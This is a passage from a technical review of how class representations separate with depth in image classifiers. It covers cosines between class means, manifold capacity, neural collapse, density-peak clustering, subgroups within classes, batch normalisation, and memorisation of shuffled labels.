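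Each class has a "full" version, with all of its roughly 1,000 images, and a "top 10%" version, with only the images that AlexNet assigned to the correct class most confidently. The AlexNet results below are for the top 10% version unless stated otherwise.

The measure of correlation at a layer is the average, over all pairs of classes a and b, of

|m(a) · m(b)| / (length of m(a) × length of m(b))

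where m(a) is the mean of class a. Fifty classes make 1,225 pairs. The bars stand for the absolute value, so a pair with cosine -0.5 counts as much as a pair with cosine 0.5. Without them the average would be useless for centred means of equal length, since it would always be about -0.02 for 50 classes.

The formula does not show whether Cohen and colleagues centred the data, but one of their controls strongly implies that they did. They shuffled the images among the 50 classes, so each group became a random mixture with a mean close to the average over all images. If that average has length 1 and the images typically lie at distance 1 from it, the mean of 100 random images deviates from it by only about 0.1. Two uncentred group means would then have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Real classes differ from each other more than random groups do, so their uncentred cosines would be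 lower. But Cohen and colleagues found lower cosines for the shuffled groups than for the real classes. Centring would produce this result, because it removes the common average and leaves only the random deviations.

If the class means were centred, the drop in their correlations with depth must come from the class-specific parts becoming less aligned, since centring removes any shared offset.

Centring also prevents the 50 class means from all pointing the same way, so a high average absolute cosine means that they lie near a few common lines, with some classes on one side and some on the other. In the pixels, for example, classes usually photographed against snow or sky could lie at one end of a brightness direction, and classes photographed in dark rooms at the other. The average would be 1 if all 50 means lay on a single line, and 1/49, or about 0.02, in a simplex arrangement. In *Representations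 and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) describe the correlations as substantial, particularly in the early stages, with a small number of shared directions accounting for much of them.

### The trained network and its controls

The average absolute cosine between class means falls with depth in the trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In copies of these networks with random weights, it stays high at every layer and does not decline.

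Linear probes can improve with depth even in an untrained network, but stacking convolutions, ReLUs and pooling steps with random weights is not enough to make the cosines between class means improve too.

The shuffled groups are a chance baseline measured on the real data. Their cosines drop at the first convolutional layer and then stay constant. The drop would be expected if a few directions, such as overall brightness, dominate the variance in the pixels and the first layer spreads that variance more evenly. In AlexNet, the chance baseline therefore seems to change too little after the first layer to explain the decline for real classes.

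Cohen and colleagues repeated the measurement on 64 ImageNet images, each from a different class, making a cloud from each image by shifting or shearing it by up to 16 pixels. After training, the correlation between the means of these clouds also falls with depth. With random weights, it falls only at the first convolutional layer. The trained network therefore spreads apart individual pictures of different objects as well as averages over whole classes.

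### How many classes a plane can split

Smaller cosines are useful only if they make the classes easier to separate. Cohen and colleagues measured separability with manifold capacity. They call the cloud of points that belongs to one object or class an object manifold. A layer's capacity is the largest number of these manifolds that a flat boundary can separate, divided by the number of units in the layer.

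Capacity is defined for P classes represented by N units. The images of each class form a cloud of points, and the whole cloud gets a random label, plus or minus. A plane separates the labels if every plus cloud is entirely on one side and every minus cloud is entirely on the other. When P and N are large, the probability that such a plane exists falls sharply from 1 to 0 as P/N passes a critical value, which is the capacity. To measure it directly, Cohen and colleagues projected the clouds onto n random directions, tried many random labellings and searched for the n at which a separating plane existed for half of them. The capacity is then P/n.

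Capacity is at most 2, which it reaches when every cloud has shrunk to a point. If each of the P classes is a set of M unrelated points, capacity is 2/M, because the plane must correctly separate M × P unrelated points.

Between these limits, the capacity depends on the shape of the clouds. For any given labelling, a small set of anchor points, at most one from each cloud, fixes the position of the separating plane. An anchor point is either one of the cloud's own points or a weighted average of them, and it changes with the labelling. The manifold radius R is the typical distance of a cloud's anchor points from the class mean, divided by the length of that mean. The manifold dimension D is the effective number of directions over which the anchor points spread. For clouds that extend in many dimensions, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky give the approximation

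capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

A set of M random points has R = √(π - 1), or about 1.46, and D = πM/(2(π - 1)), or about 0.73M. The formula then gives exactly 2/M, as it should.

| AlexNet, most confident images | Early layers | Last layer before the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimension | Above 80 | About 20 |
| Manifold radius | Above 1.4 (pixels) | 0.8 |
| Capacity from the formula, with D = 80 and R = 1.4 at the start | About 0.019 | About 0.13 |
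| Units needed to split 50 classes at random | About 2,650 | About 390 |

At the pixel layer, the class radius is close to the value for random points, so the images of a class are hardly easier to separate with a flat boundary than images picked at random. The shuffled control shows the same thing, since its capacity, radius and dimension stay at about the real classes' pixel-layer values throughout the network.

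The class clouds become easier to separate mainly because they extend in fewer directions, and less because they become smaller. In the formula, a fourfold fall in dimension multiplies the capacity by 4, and the fall in radius from 1.4 to 0.8 multiplies it by about 1.7. Cohen and colleagues tested this by replacing each cloud with a ball. When the balls had each layer's true dimension but the radius from the pixel layer, they reached 90 per cent of the full capacity in early layers and 55 per cent in the last ones. When they had the true radius but the dimension from the pixel layer, capacity improved only slightly.

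The dimension rises in some intermediate layers before it falls, and most of the gain in capacity comes after the last convolutional block.

Cohen and colleagues removed the few directions that the class means share before measuring radius and dimension, so these measures exclude the effect of correlated means. They tested that effect separately by moving the means to random positions without changing the shape of any cloud. Capacity rose most in the early layers, where the real means are most strongly correlated. This is direct evidence that aligned class means make random groups of classes harder to separate. It also shows that most of the gain from spreading the means occurs before the last layers, where capacity grows further because of changes in the clouds' shapes.

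Random labellings are a demanding and rather artificial test. Capacity averages over all ways of dividing the classes, most of which have no practical use. A network that only has to distinguish animals from vehicles could benefit from class means that cluster into those two groups, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that clustering can help with specific tasks.

### What ReLU and pooling do

Cohen and colleagues also compared the clouds just before and after individual operations in AlexNet and VGG-16. Several operations raise some measures and lower others.

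| Operation | Cosines between class means | Radius | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Usually fall | Usually falls | Usually rises |
| Max pooling | Usually rise | Falls | Falls |
| Convolutions and ReLUs, ending in pooling | Fall consistently | Tends to fall | Tends to fall |
| Fully connected layer and ReLU | May rise | Falls | Falls |

A convolution or a fully connected layer taken alone has no consistent effect.

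The ReLU gives all representations a shared offset, which can bring raw representations closer together, but centring removes this offset, so the measured correlation can still fall. Take two images whose activations before the ReLU follow a bell curve around zero, with a cosine of 0.5 between them. After the ReLU, a standard calculation gives a cosine of about 0.61 without centring. Subtracting the average activation, which the ReLU has made positive, reduces it to about 0.43. For a pair that starts at -0.5, the figures are 0.11 without centring and -0.31 with it. This calculation is for single images and idealised activations, but it gives the same sign as the measurements on class means.

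Cohen and colleagues suggest that pooling raises the correlation because it combines neighbouring positions. Combining them would blur the fine detail that differs between classes and keep the coarse layout that many classes share.

These opposing effects help explain the flat line for random weights. A convolutional block lowers the correlation only if its weights make the ReLU lower it by more than pooling raises it, which random weights don't do.

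### Angles between class axes and what they are worth

Cohen and colleagues also measured the alignment between the axes along which different classes vary, and found that it decreases after the first layers. This is the closest numerical match to the class-axis plots, but it is not exact, because the class axis is only the first of a class's many axes. The main observation from Hoyt and Owen's two networks was that classes vary in similar ways in early layers and in more distinct ways in later ones, and this measurement extends that observation to ImageNet classifiers.

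Cohen and colleagues controlled the alignment in artificial clouds and found that it had only a small effect on capacity. This is consistent with Hoyt and Owen's VGG, where the axes of the car and truck clouds were nearly orthogonal several layers before the clouds separated.

Theory goes further and implies that orthogonal axes can even be a slight disadvantage. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, calculated the capacity for an idealised case in which every cloud is a sphere, every pair of class means has the same correlation ψ, and matching axes of any two classes have correlation λ. When the plane only has to separate the clouds, with no required gap, the capacity for spheres of a given dimension depends on a single ratio:

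(radius × √(1 - λ)) / (length of class mean × √(1 - ψ))

A smaller ratio means a higher capacity. To see where the square roots come from, suppose the class means have length 1 and every pair has cosine ψ. Each mean then consists of a shared part with squared length ψ and a class-specific part with squared length 1 - ψ. Only the class-specific part helps to tell classes apart, so the effective length of each mean is √(1 - ψ). The means lose about 16 per cent of their length when ψ is 0.3 and about 68 per cent when ψ is 0.9.

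Shared axes, by contrast, make classes easier to separate. If all the clouds stretch in the same directions, the separating plane can run parallel to those directions, so only variation that differs between classes makes separation harder. Wakhloo and colleagues found that high-dimensional spheres with identical axes are as easy to separate as single points.

The near-parallel axes in the early layers therefore do not by themselves hinder classification. For example, a readout can ignore a brightness change that affects all classes alike. But the model assumes that the directions of variation are unrelated to the class means. That assumption fails for the comets in Hoyt and Owen's later layers, where increasing the angle between two class axes also increases the angle between the class means, which helps classification.

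Wakhloo and colleagues also found that the method of removing shared directions before estimating capacity substantially overestimated the capacity of later layers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. For AlexNet and VGG-16 trained with labels, Cohen and colleagues found that the estimates agreed well with directly measured capacity. This error does not affect the cosines between class means, which are calculated directly from the data.

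### Distance from the simplex arrangement

The mean absolute cosine shows how far class means are from being orthogonal, but neural collapse predicts slightly more than 90 degrees. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured the distance from that exact prediction at each layer. For C classes, their measure is the average over all pairs of

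|cosine between the two centred class means + 1/(C - 1)|

The measure is zero only if every pair of class means has cosine -1/(C - 1), as in the simplex arrangement. With ten classes, an exactly orthogonal pair contributes 0.11. Because the absolute value is taken for each pair separately, the measure is also above zero for uneven arrangements whose average cosine is -1/(C - 1). For the earlier example of four class means at a, a, -a and -a, it is 0.89.

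Parker and colleagues trained MLP6, which has six fully connected layers of 4,096 units, and two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, on each of five data sets. Three of these, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, appeared in the earlier experiments. The other two were SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs in a hundred classes. Training continued after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, because neural collapse appears in that late phase.

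In most of these combinations, the angles between class means keep getting closer to the simplex angle through the last layers. The lengths of the class means also become more equal with depth, though less consistently.

Within-class variation changes differently with depth. Parker and colleagues found that, relative to the spread between class means, it falls roughly linearly through the shallower layers and then levels off. Images of the same class draw together mostly in the early layers, while the later layers keep rearranging the classes relative to each other. But Masarczyk and colleagues found that the spread within classes kept shrinking in the late layers of their VGG-19, so the levelling-off may depend on the network or on how the spread is measured.

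In a third measurement, Parker and colleagues assigned every image to the nearest class mean at each layer and counted how often the result differed from the network's final answer. This indicates whether the extra separation in the later layers helps classification. The disagreement also levels off in most cases, but deeper in the network than within-class variation does. They attribute the delay to the widening angles between class means, which would still improve classification after within-class variation has stopped falling. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the angles. The disagreement reaches zero in the shallower layers on MNIST and SVHN, but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100.

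On CIFAR-100, unlike the other data sets, training did not reduce within-class variation much at any depth, and the measurements were noisy. Parker and colleagues give no explanation. The estimates may be less stable because CIFAR-100 has at most 600 images per class, while the ten-class data sets have thousands, but the task is also much harder. This result weakens any claim that within-class variation is generally low in deep layers, since most practical classification problems are closer to CIFAR-100 than to MNIST.

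The training objective probably favoured collapse. Parker and colleagues minimised the squared error between the network's scores and their target values, instead of the more common cross-entropy loss, partly because earlier work had found that squared error produces more collapse. Replacing the ReLU with two other activation functions made little difference to the results.

### Where the measurements agree

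The earlier *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (Chung, 2017) also found that the correlation between centred class means fell steadily through GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. Chung had selected 22 classes that already had low overlap with each other (roughly 0.3), because ImageNet classes in general had surprisingly high overlaps.

| Study | Measure of correlation between class means | Classes | Main change with depth |
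|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Average absolute cosine, apparently centred | 50 at a time, drawn from 1,000 | Falls through the convolutional blocks, and may rise in fully connected ones |
| Parker and colleagues | Average distance from the simplex cosine, centred | All 10 or 100 | Usually keeps falling to the last layers |
| Chung | Average signed cosine, centred | 22, selected for low overlap | Falls gradually |

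The studies' results agree on the direction of the change but differ in the last layers. Fully connected layers do not inherently raise the correlation, because MLP6 has only fully connected layers and the angles between its class means generally keep widening to the end. Differences in task and training are a more likely explanation. Parker and colleagues trained their networks on at most a hundred classes, until the networks made no errors on the training images. AlexNet is trained on a thousand classes, many of them closely related, such as breeds of dog, and its training stops well short of perfect accuracy. This training may push the class means less strongly toward even spacing, or give them less opportunity to reach it.

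The evidence is also limited to class means computed from training images. Chung and Parker and colleagues state this directly. Cohen and colleagues' full classes have about 1,000 images each, and only the ImageNet training set has that many. Networks usually separate their training images better than new ones, so the cosines for new images could be larger in the late layers. In the comets in Hoyt and Owen's VGG, however, held-out images reached further from the core than training images did, which hints that the difference may not be simple.

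The top 10% selection could exaggerate the late decline in a similar way. The images in the AlexNet clouds were selected using AlexNet's own output, and images that the network classifies with high confidence are likely to lie far from other classes in its last layers. The selection has less influence on the early layers, which are further from the output. The control with random weights used the same images, so the selection cannot fully explain the decline, but it may make the trained network's decline look steeper than it would be for all images. The networks in these studies are all convolutional or fully connected. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them, have no fixed sequence of convolution and pooling, so the results for individual operations do not apply to them directly.

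Averages over pairs also hide the pairs that matter most for errors. If 10 of the 1,225 pairs in a set of 50 classes had a cosine of 0.6 in the last layer and the rest were orthogonal, the average absolute cosine would be about 0.005, lower than in a perfect simplex arrangement. A network could therefore have an almost ideal average while the means of its most easily confused classes were only 53 degrees apart.

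## Similar classes and subgroups within a class

In the networks that researchers have examined group by group, distinctive classes and broad groups of classes separate at earlier layers than classes that look alike. Subgroups within a single class, such as two kinds of handbag, are distinct in the middle layers but become more similar towards the output, where the training objective does not reward keeping them apart.

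### The order of separation in Fashion-MNIST

Hoyt and Owen made t-SNE plots of the Fashion-MNIST test pictures at 16 layers of the ResNet50. At layer 17, the first one plotted, trousers already form a separate cluster, and bags do to a lesser extent. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots start as one connected group. Sandals separate from it by layer 69, and sneakers and ankle boots separate from each other by layer 101. T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts stay merged until close to layer 173, the last one plotted.

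The order matches the network's mistakes on the 10,000 test pictures.

| Classes | Separate by layer | Average mistakes per pair of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Trousers and each other class | 17 | 3 |
| Sandals and each other kind of footwear | 69 | 15 |
| Sneakers and ankle boots | 101 | 51 |
| The five upper-body classes | About 173 | 66 |

The network confused some pairs of upper-body classes much more often than others. It confused T-shirts and shirts 180 times but T-shirts and coats only 4 times, yet both pairs belong to the cluster that splits up in the later layers. Shirts probably link the other four classes in that cluster, since the network confused shirts with all of them and t-SNE keeps neighbours together.

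The early separation of trousers is weak evidence about the first layers, because few other garments share their outline and they may form a cluster even in the raw pixels. This network also started from ImageNet weights. In the VGG, which started from random weights, clusters form later, and the cat and dog clusters still touch at layer 56.

### Density peaks in ImageNet networks

t-SNE squeezes each layer into two dimensions. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, looked for clusters in the full space instead, without using the class labels. For each image, they estimated the local density from the volume that its k nearest neighbours occupy. An image is a density peak if it has a higher density than all its k neighbours and is not itself a neighbour of any denser image. Every other image joins the same peak as its nearest neighbour of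 higher density, so that following these links always leads uphill.

Between two peaks lies a saddle, the densest point on their shared border, like a pass between two mountains. Two peaks count as separate only if

log(density at the lower peak) - log(density at the saddle) ≥ 2Z √((4k + 2) / (k(k + 1)))

where Z sets the level of confidence. With k = 30 and Z = 1, the peak must be about twice as dense as the saddle. If it is not, the method merges the two.

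Doimo and colleagues mainly studied ResNet152, a 152-layer network trained on the thousand ImageNet classes. They took 300 classes at random and 300 training images from each, 90,000 in all. About 95 per cent of ImageNet images show an animal or an artefact, in nearly equal numbers.

| Layer | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two large ones, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 to 142 | Two large ones, mostly animals and mostly artefacts |
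| 145 | Smaller ones appear, such as arachnids, four-wheeled vehicles and a few similar dog breeds |
| 148 | Many more, some for groups such as birds or ships and some for single classes such as piggy banks |
| 152 | About one per class |

The early split between light and dark images fits the suggestion that shared variation in brightness keeps class axes nearly parallel in early layers.

The animal and artefact peaks are far from pure. Doimo and colleagues scored them with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 when clusters are unrelated to a given grouping and 1 when they match it. The index reached only 0.22 for animals and artefacts. If the two groups were equal in size and so were the two clusters, that score would mean roughly 73 per cent of the images were in the right cluster. The index for the 300 single classes stayed at 0 until layer 142 and then rose to 0.55.

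The nearest neighbours changed just as late. At layer 142, on average only 10 per cent of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, though this was about 30 times the chance level for 300 classes. The share then jumped to 72 per cent within a few layers. In the middle of the network, replacing half of an image's neighbours took 20 to 30 layers, but after layer 142 a single layer replaced 45 per cent. Doimo and colleagues compare this change to nucleation, the sudden appearance of ordered clusters in a liquid. They repeated the neighbour measurement on ten more networks, including VGG, DenseNet and GoogLeNet models, and found the same late jump.

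The position of the jump may depend partly on the network's design. Layer 142 is at the border between two blocks, where ResNet152 reduces the resolution, and neighbours also change noticeably at other such borders. The task matters too, as Doimo and colleagues report in the appendix that ResNet152 showed a sharp transition only on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, and on a harder version of MNIST with shrunken and displaced digits, the share of neighbours from the same class rose more smoothly. In ordinary MNIST, 78 per cent of neighbours in the raw pixels already shared a class.

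The output layer has a peak for each class, but the peaks are not evenly spaced. Doimo and colleagues built a tree by joining the peaks with the highest saddles between them first. Among the animals, the tree's first division separates mammals from the rest. Lower branches contain dogs, reptiles, birds and insects, and within the dog branch the highest saddles connect similar breeds. In a perfect simplex arrangement, all class means would be equally far apart, so they could not produce such a tree.

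### Why neighbours change suddenly while angles widen gradually

An image's nearest neighbours can change suddenly even when the angle between class means changes steadily. Suppose that each of 300 classes has 300 images that form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 dimensions, and that every class mean has length 7.1. Two images of the same class are typically 14.1 apart. If every pair of class means is 41 degrees apart, two images of different classes are typically 15.0 apart, and random variation can easily hide the difference. Images from other classes also outnumber those from an image's own class by 299 to 1, so only about one in twenty of its 30 nearest neighbours shares its class. At 60 degrees, roughly three in ten do. At 90 degrees, images of different classes are typically 17.3 apart, and more than nine in ten neighbours share the image's class.

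The broad groups are also consistent with the falling cosines. If a layer distinguished only animals from artefacts, all the centred class means would lie on one line, with an average absolute cosine of 1. The average falls as each mean gains a larger component that the others don't share, and this can continue for many layers before nearest neighbours begin to share a class. Doimo and colleagues also computed linear CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of the images in two layers. Similarity to the output layer rose steadily from the early layers on, even though nearest neighbours in the same network changed abruptly.

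Reddy (2026), in *Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations*, measured which classes remain mixed as a network separates them. The method models random steps from one image to another, with steps to nearby images more likely. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the share of steps that stayed within a class rose from about 15 per cent after the first layer to 71 per cent in the last stage. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 2 to 14 per cent. Among the CIFAR-100 steps that left a class, the share that ended in another class of the same superclass, such as aquatic mammals, rose from 5.4 to 8.4 per cent, against 4.0 per cent by chance. The remaining mixing was therefore increasingly between related classes, although most steps that left a class still ended in an unrelated one.

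Classifiers also learn broad groups first during training. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, measured how often a ResNet-50 placed ImageNet pictures in the correct one of three groups: animals, artefacts and everything else. It reached 95 per cent of its final accuracy on these groups after 6 epochs, compared with 64 epochs for three random groups of the same sizes. But linear probes identified the broad groups much less accurately from the middle layers than from the later layers. The middle layers evidently only partly separate animals from artefacts, which agrees with the impure peaks in ResNet152.

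Longer training may weaken the similarity between related classes in the last layers. Malashin and colleagues compared the distances between classes in the network with those in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. In the last layers, the correlation reached 0.6 midway through training and then declined. They interpret the decline as a step towards neural collapse.

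### Two kinds of bag

In Hoyt and Owen's t-SNE plots for a ResNet50, bags form two widely separated clusters up to layer 49, even though they all have the same training label. One cluster contains purses with a handle well above the body of the bag. The other contains clutches, which have no strap, and satchels, whose straps lie close to the bag. By about layer 91 the two clusters are connected, and by layers 163 to 173 they appear to have merged.

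To look for such subgroups systematically, Hoyt and Owen projected the images of each class onto its class axis and ranked them from most to least typical. They divided the projections by the spread of all ten classes along that axis and drew a histogram for each layer. If a class contains two kinds of image that separate along its axis, the histogram has two humps, and the images at the two ends of the ranking show how the kinds differ.

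The histogram for bags has two humps by layer 27. At layer 173 the humps nearly touch but are still visible, and the pictures at the two ends show different kinds of bag. The two kinds can therefore still be told apart at this layer, even though t-SNE shows a single cluster.

The histogram for sandals also has two humps in the middle layers, although t-SNE did not show two clear groups there. The humps fade much earlier than those for bags, and the histogram becomes lopsided. At layer 173, flat sandals are still at one end of the ranking and high-heeled ones at the other. The histogram for trousers does not have two humps, and the trousers at the two ends of the ranking are not strikingly different.

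Two subgroups can still be distinguishable when their combined histogram has a single hump. Two equal bell curves merge into one hump when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, but at exactly that distance a cut halfway between them still sorts 84 per cent of the images correctly. The subgroups may also differ in other directions. If they differ by only one standard deviation along each of 16 independent directions, each of the 16 histograms has a single hump, but a linear classifier that combines the directions sorts about 98 per cent of the images correctly.

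The class axis can also change direction between layers. In a comet-shaped cloud, it runs from the core to the tip of the tail, and if the tail is thin, the histogram of values along the axis is lopsided. The humps in the sandal histogram may have faded partly because the axis came to follow the length of the comet rather than the difference between flat and heeled sandals.

### Erased, or only too small to see

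A firmer test needs known subgroups that are left out of the training labels. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five without regard to meaning, with pairs such as airplanes and dogs or cats and ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five coarse labels until it made no errors on the training images and its representations approached neural collapse.

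At a coarse scale, the representations in the last layer before the readout formed five tight clusters. Each contained two smaller clusters, one for each original class, which remained after 1,000 epochs. The smaller clusters barely affect the standard measure of collapse because it compares within-class variation with the distance between classes. If two coarse classes are 100 units apart, two subgroups 1 unit apart look like a single point at that scale. But if each subgroup has a standard deviation of 0.1, the two subgroups are ten standard deviations apart.

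Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the original labels. They reduced each coarse class to two dimensions with t-SNE, split it into two clusters with a standard algorithm and used the clusters as new labels to train a linear readout. On test images, this readout identified the original ten classes with more than 93 per cent accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. But the procedure relied on knowing that each coarse class had two parts, and they matched the clusters to class names in whichever way gave the best score.

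They also made the opposite change, randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. The representations first formed ten clusters, one for each original class. By the end of training, the network had begun to separate the two halves of each class, but they remained closer to each other than to other classes.

A network may need separate features to recognise airplanes and dogs even when they share a label, because they have little in common. Flat and heeled sandals are much more alike. To study similar subgroups, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each of which combines five related classes. Some subgroups were hard to tell apart in t-SNE plots. Bicycles mixed with motorcycles, though both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. The subgroups separated much better when the superclasses were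 random mixtures.

The result also depends on the architecture. A DenseNet preserved the original CIFAR-10 classes, as the ResNet did, but in a VGG, images from two merged classes were about as close to each other as images from a single class, even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain the exception. They measured the average squared distance between images, which can miss a real difference. For example, if two subgroups in 100 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension and their centers are four standard deviations apart, the average squared distance is 200 within a subgroup and 216 between the two, yet a linear classifier could separate them almost perfectly. A linear probe on the VGG would be a better test of whether the subgroups are gone.

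Ordinary training may not come close to erasing subgroups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked within-class variation in a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, two standard image datasets with known subgroups, and found no strong evidence that it collapsed within the usual number of training steps.

Subgroups in a late layer can be useful for splitting a class. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) reports two clear clusters within each of the ImageNet classes bison and ox at a late layer of InceptionV3, but none within cat, ibex or bighorn. After a manual check of the clusters, it splits bison and ox into two classes each and retrains only the last layer on the resulting 1,002 classes, with no loss of accuracy. The retrained layer could therefore use distinctions that were absent from the original labels.

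*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that learned to match pictures of organisms with their taxonomic names, so its training differs from that of an ordinary classifier. In this model, the differences between individuals of one species lay in directions orthogonal to the differences between species. A linear readout can ignore variation in those directions, however large it is, which suggests that such distinctions can persist without disturbing classification.

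## Experiments that vary depth, training and loss

Measurements on a trained network cannot show what spread its class directions apart, because depth, starting weights, labels and training objective all affect those directions at once. Each experiment below changes one of these factors and holds the others roughly fixed.

### Random networks with and without batch normalisation

Batch normalisation can make a network's representations nearly orthogonal before the network is trained on any labels. This common step rescales each unit's activations to a standard size over a batch, the small group of images that the network processes together. The usual version also subtracts the unit's average activation over the batch.

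Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, passed two inputs through 50 random layers of 32 units each and repeated the test 20 times. Without batch normalisation, the two representations became more and more parallel with depth, even when the inputs were orthogonal. With batch normalisation, they became nearly orthogonal, even when the inputs were almost parallel.

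Without normalisation, each random layer stretches some directions more than others, and the differences multiply from layer to layer. Eventually one direction dominates and every input lies close to the same line. ReLUs also align the inputs, because they give them all a shared positive offset. In a very wide random network, two inputs that start orthogonal have a cosine similarity of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten.

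Batch normalisation reverses this. Suppose two inputs are nearly parallel, so they share a large component and differ only in a small one. Each unit in a random layer combines the two components with random weights. Most units respond mainly to the shared component, but a few give it almost no weight and respond mainly to the difference. Those few have small activations, which batch normalisation scales up to the size of the rest. The difference therefore makes up a larger share of the new representation, and the next layer repeats the process.

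The effect is easy to calculate for a batch of two input vectors of equal length in wide layers without ReLUs or mean subtraction. If the ratio of the squared size of their common component to that of their difference is r before a layer, it is √r after it.

| Layers passed | Ratio of common component to difference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
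| 4 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

For larger batches, Daneshmand and colleagues define an orthogonality gap, which is zero when all n inputs in the batch have equal length and are mutually orthogonal. In layers of d units, they prove that the expected gap after ℓ + 1 layers is at most

2(1 - 2α/3)^ℓ + 3n/(α√d)

The number α measures how far the inputs are from being linearly dependent, and the proof assumes that it stays above a fixed positive value at every layer. In simulations, this assumption held when the width grew roughly as the square of the batch size. The first term shrinks exponentially with depth, while the second does not depend on depth and falls as one over the square root of the width, as does the typical cosine between random vectors.

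The theorem covers only networks without ReLUs. In ReLU networks with 30 hidden layers, given batches of eight CIFAR-10 images, the gap fell and then levelled off with batch normalisation, but grew without it. Daneshmand and colleagues conjecture that the dot products in such networks settle into a fixed pattern, which need not be exactly orthogonal.

These results concern individual inputs and don't depend on labels. Batch normalisation pushes the representations of two cars apart just as it does those of a car and a truck. If it made the representations of all images orthogonal unit vectors, the class means, each taken over 100 images, would also be orthogonal. But each image would be 0.995 from its own class mean and 1.005 from any other, and a new image would be equally far from all the means. Orthogonality alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned its classes.

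Batch normalisation alone cannot explain the falling cosines in trained classifiers either. In Cohen and colleagues' untrained control networks, class means stayed correlated at every layer, even in ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation. The theorem does not cover residual networks such as ResNet-50.

Starting with orthogonal representations seems to make very deep networks easier to train. Daneshmand and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. Deeper networks started with a larger orthogonality gap and had a higher training loss after 30 epochs, and in a 20-layer network the gap shrank during training. When the researchers chose starting weights that made the representations orthogonal, the slowdown with depth largely disappeared. Similar starting weights sped up training in an 80-layer convolutional network but slowed it in a 20-layer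 one, so the benefit depends on depth. These tests measured training loss, so they don't show that orthogonal starts improve accuracy on new images.

### Shuffled labels

Changing the labels shows which layers respond to them. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) shuffled half the labels of CIFAR-100 and trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 until they fitted more than 99 per cent of the training set or reached 1,000 epochs. A network can fit the shuffled labels only by memorising them, because they carry no information about the pictures.

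They then grouped the mislabelled images by the false label used in training and, separately, by the true label. For each grouping, they measured capacity, radius, dimension and the correlation between class means at every layer, using the methods of Cohen and colleagues on 50 images from each of the 100 classes.

| Images and grouping | When test accuracy peaks | After memorisation |
|---|---|---|
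| Correctly labelled images | Separability rises with depth | Much the same |
| Mislabelled images, by true class | Rises with depth, as for test images | Rises, then falls in the last layers |
| Mislabelled images, by false label | No better than random points at any layer | Still very low in early layers, rises sharply in the last ones |

When test accuracy peaked, the networks assigned many mislabelled images to their true class, even though they had been trained on the wrong labels. They memorised the wrong labels later in training, mostly in layers near the output. This memorisation appeared from the twelfth of the 13 convolutional layers onwards in VGG-16, in the last two layers measured in ResNet-18 and, more weakly, in the last three in AlexNet. Earlier layers continued to group mislabelled images by what they showed.

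A further test supports this location. Stephenson and colleagues took the fully trained VGG-16 and reset the weights of its last convolutional layer to their values at an earlier epoch, leaving everything else unchanged, including the three fully connected layers that follow. The resulting network's accuracy on test images was more than 90 per cent of the best accuracy reached before memorisation.

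Stephenson and colleagues attribute memorisation to falls in the radius and dimension of the clouds, not to a change in the correlation between class means. A likely reason is that the means of randomly mixed groups are already close to uncorrelated after the first layer, as Cohen and colleagues showed with shuffled groups. The correlation can't fall much further, so a network that memorises such groups has to reshape the clouds instead.

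They also built an artificial data set in which this is true by design. Each class is a sphere of radius 5 centred at distance 1 from the origin. The centres form opposite pairs, and each pair is at right angles to the others. The correlation between class means is therefore close to zero in the input, yet the spheres overlap so much that no flat boundary can separate them. A five-layer network trained on this data with half the labels shuffled showed much the same pattern. The true classes became easier to separate with depth, and memorisation came later in training.

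Stephenson and colleagues also varied the width of a ResNet-18 trained with 10 per cent of the labels shuffled. As the network grew wider, test accuracy rose, dipped and rose again. The dimension of the clouds reversed direction in a similar way, but the correlation between class means did not.

Early in training, correct labels affect the weights more than random ones because their updates add up. At the readout, each image pushes the weights of its labelled class towards its own activations minus the average over all images. Images that belong to the same class push in similar directions, while the pushes from randomly labelled images mostly cancel. Near the start of training, the contribution of the shuffled labels shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of images. This explains when memorisation happens, but not why it appears suddenly in the last layers. Stephenson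 and colleagues tested one possible explanation and found that the early layers did not receive weaker training signals.

### Adding layers after the classes are separable

Two studies found that networks finish spreading the classes apart at about the same layer, however many layers follow. If depth itself caused the spreading, a deeper network would take more layers to finish it.

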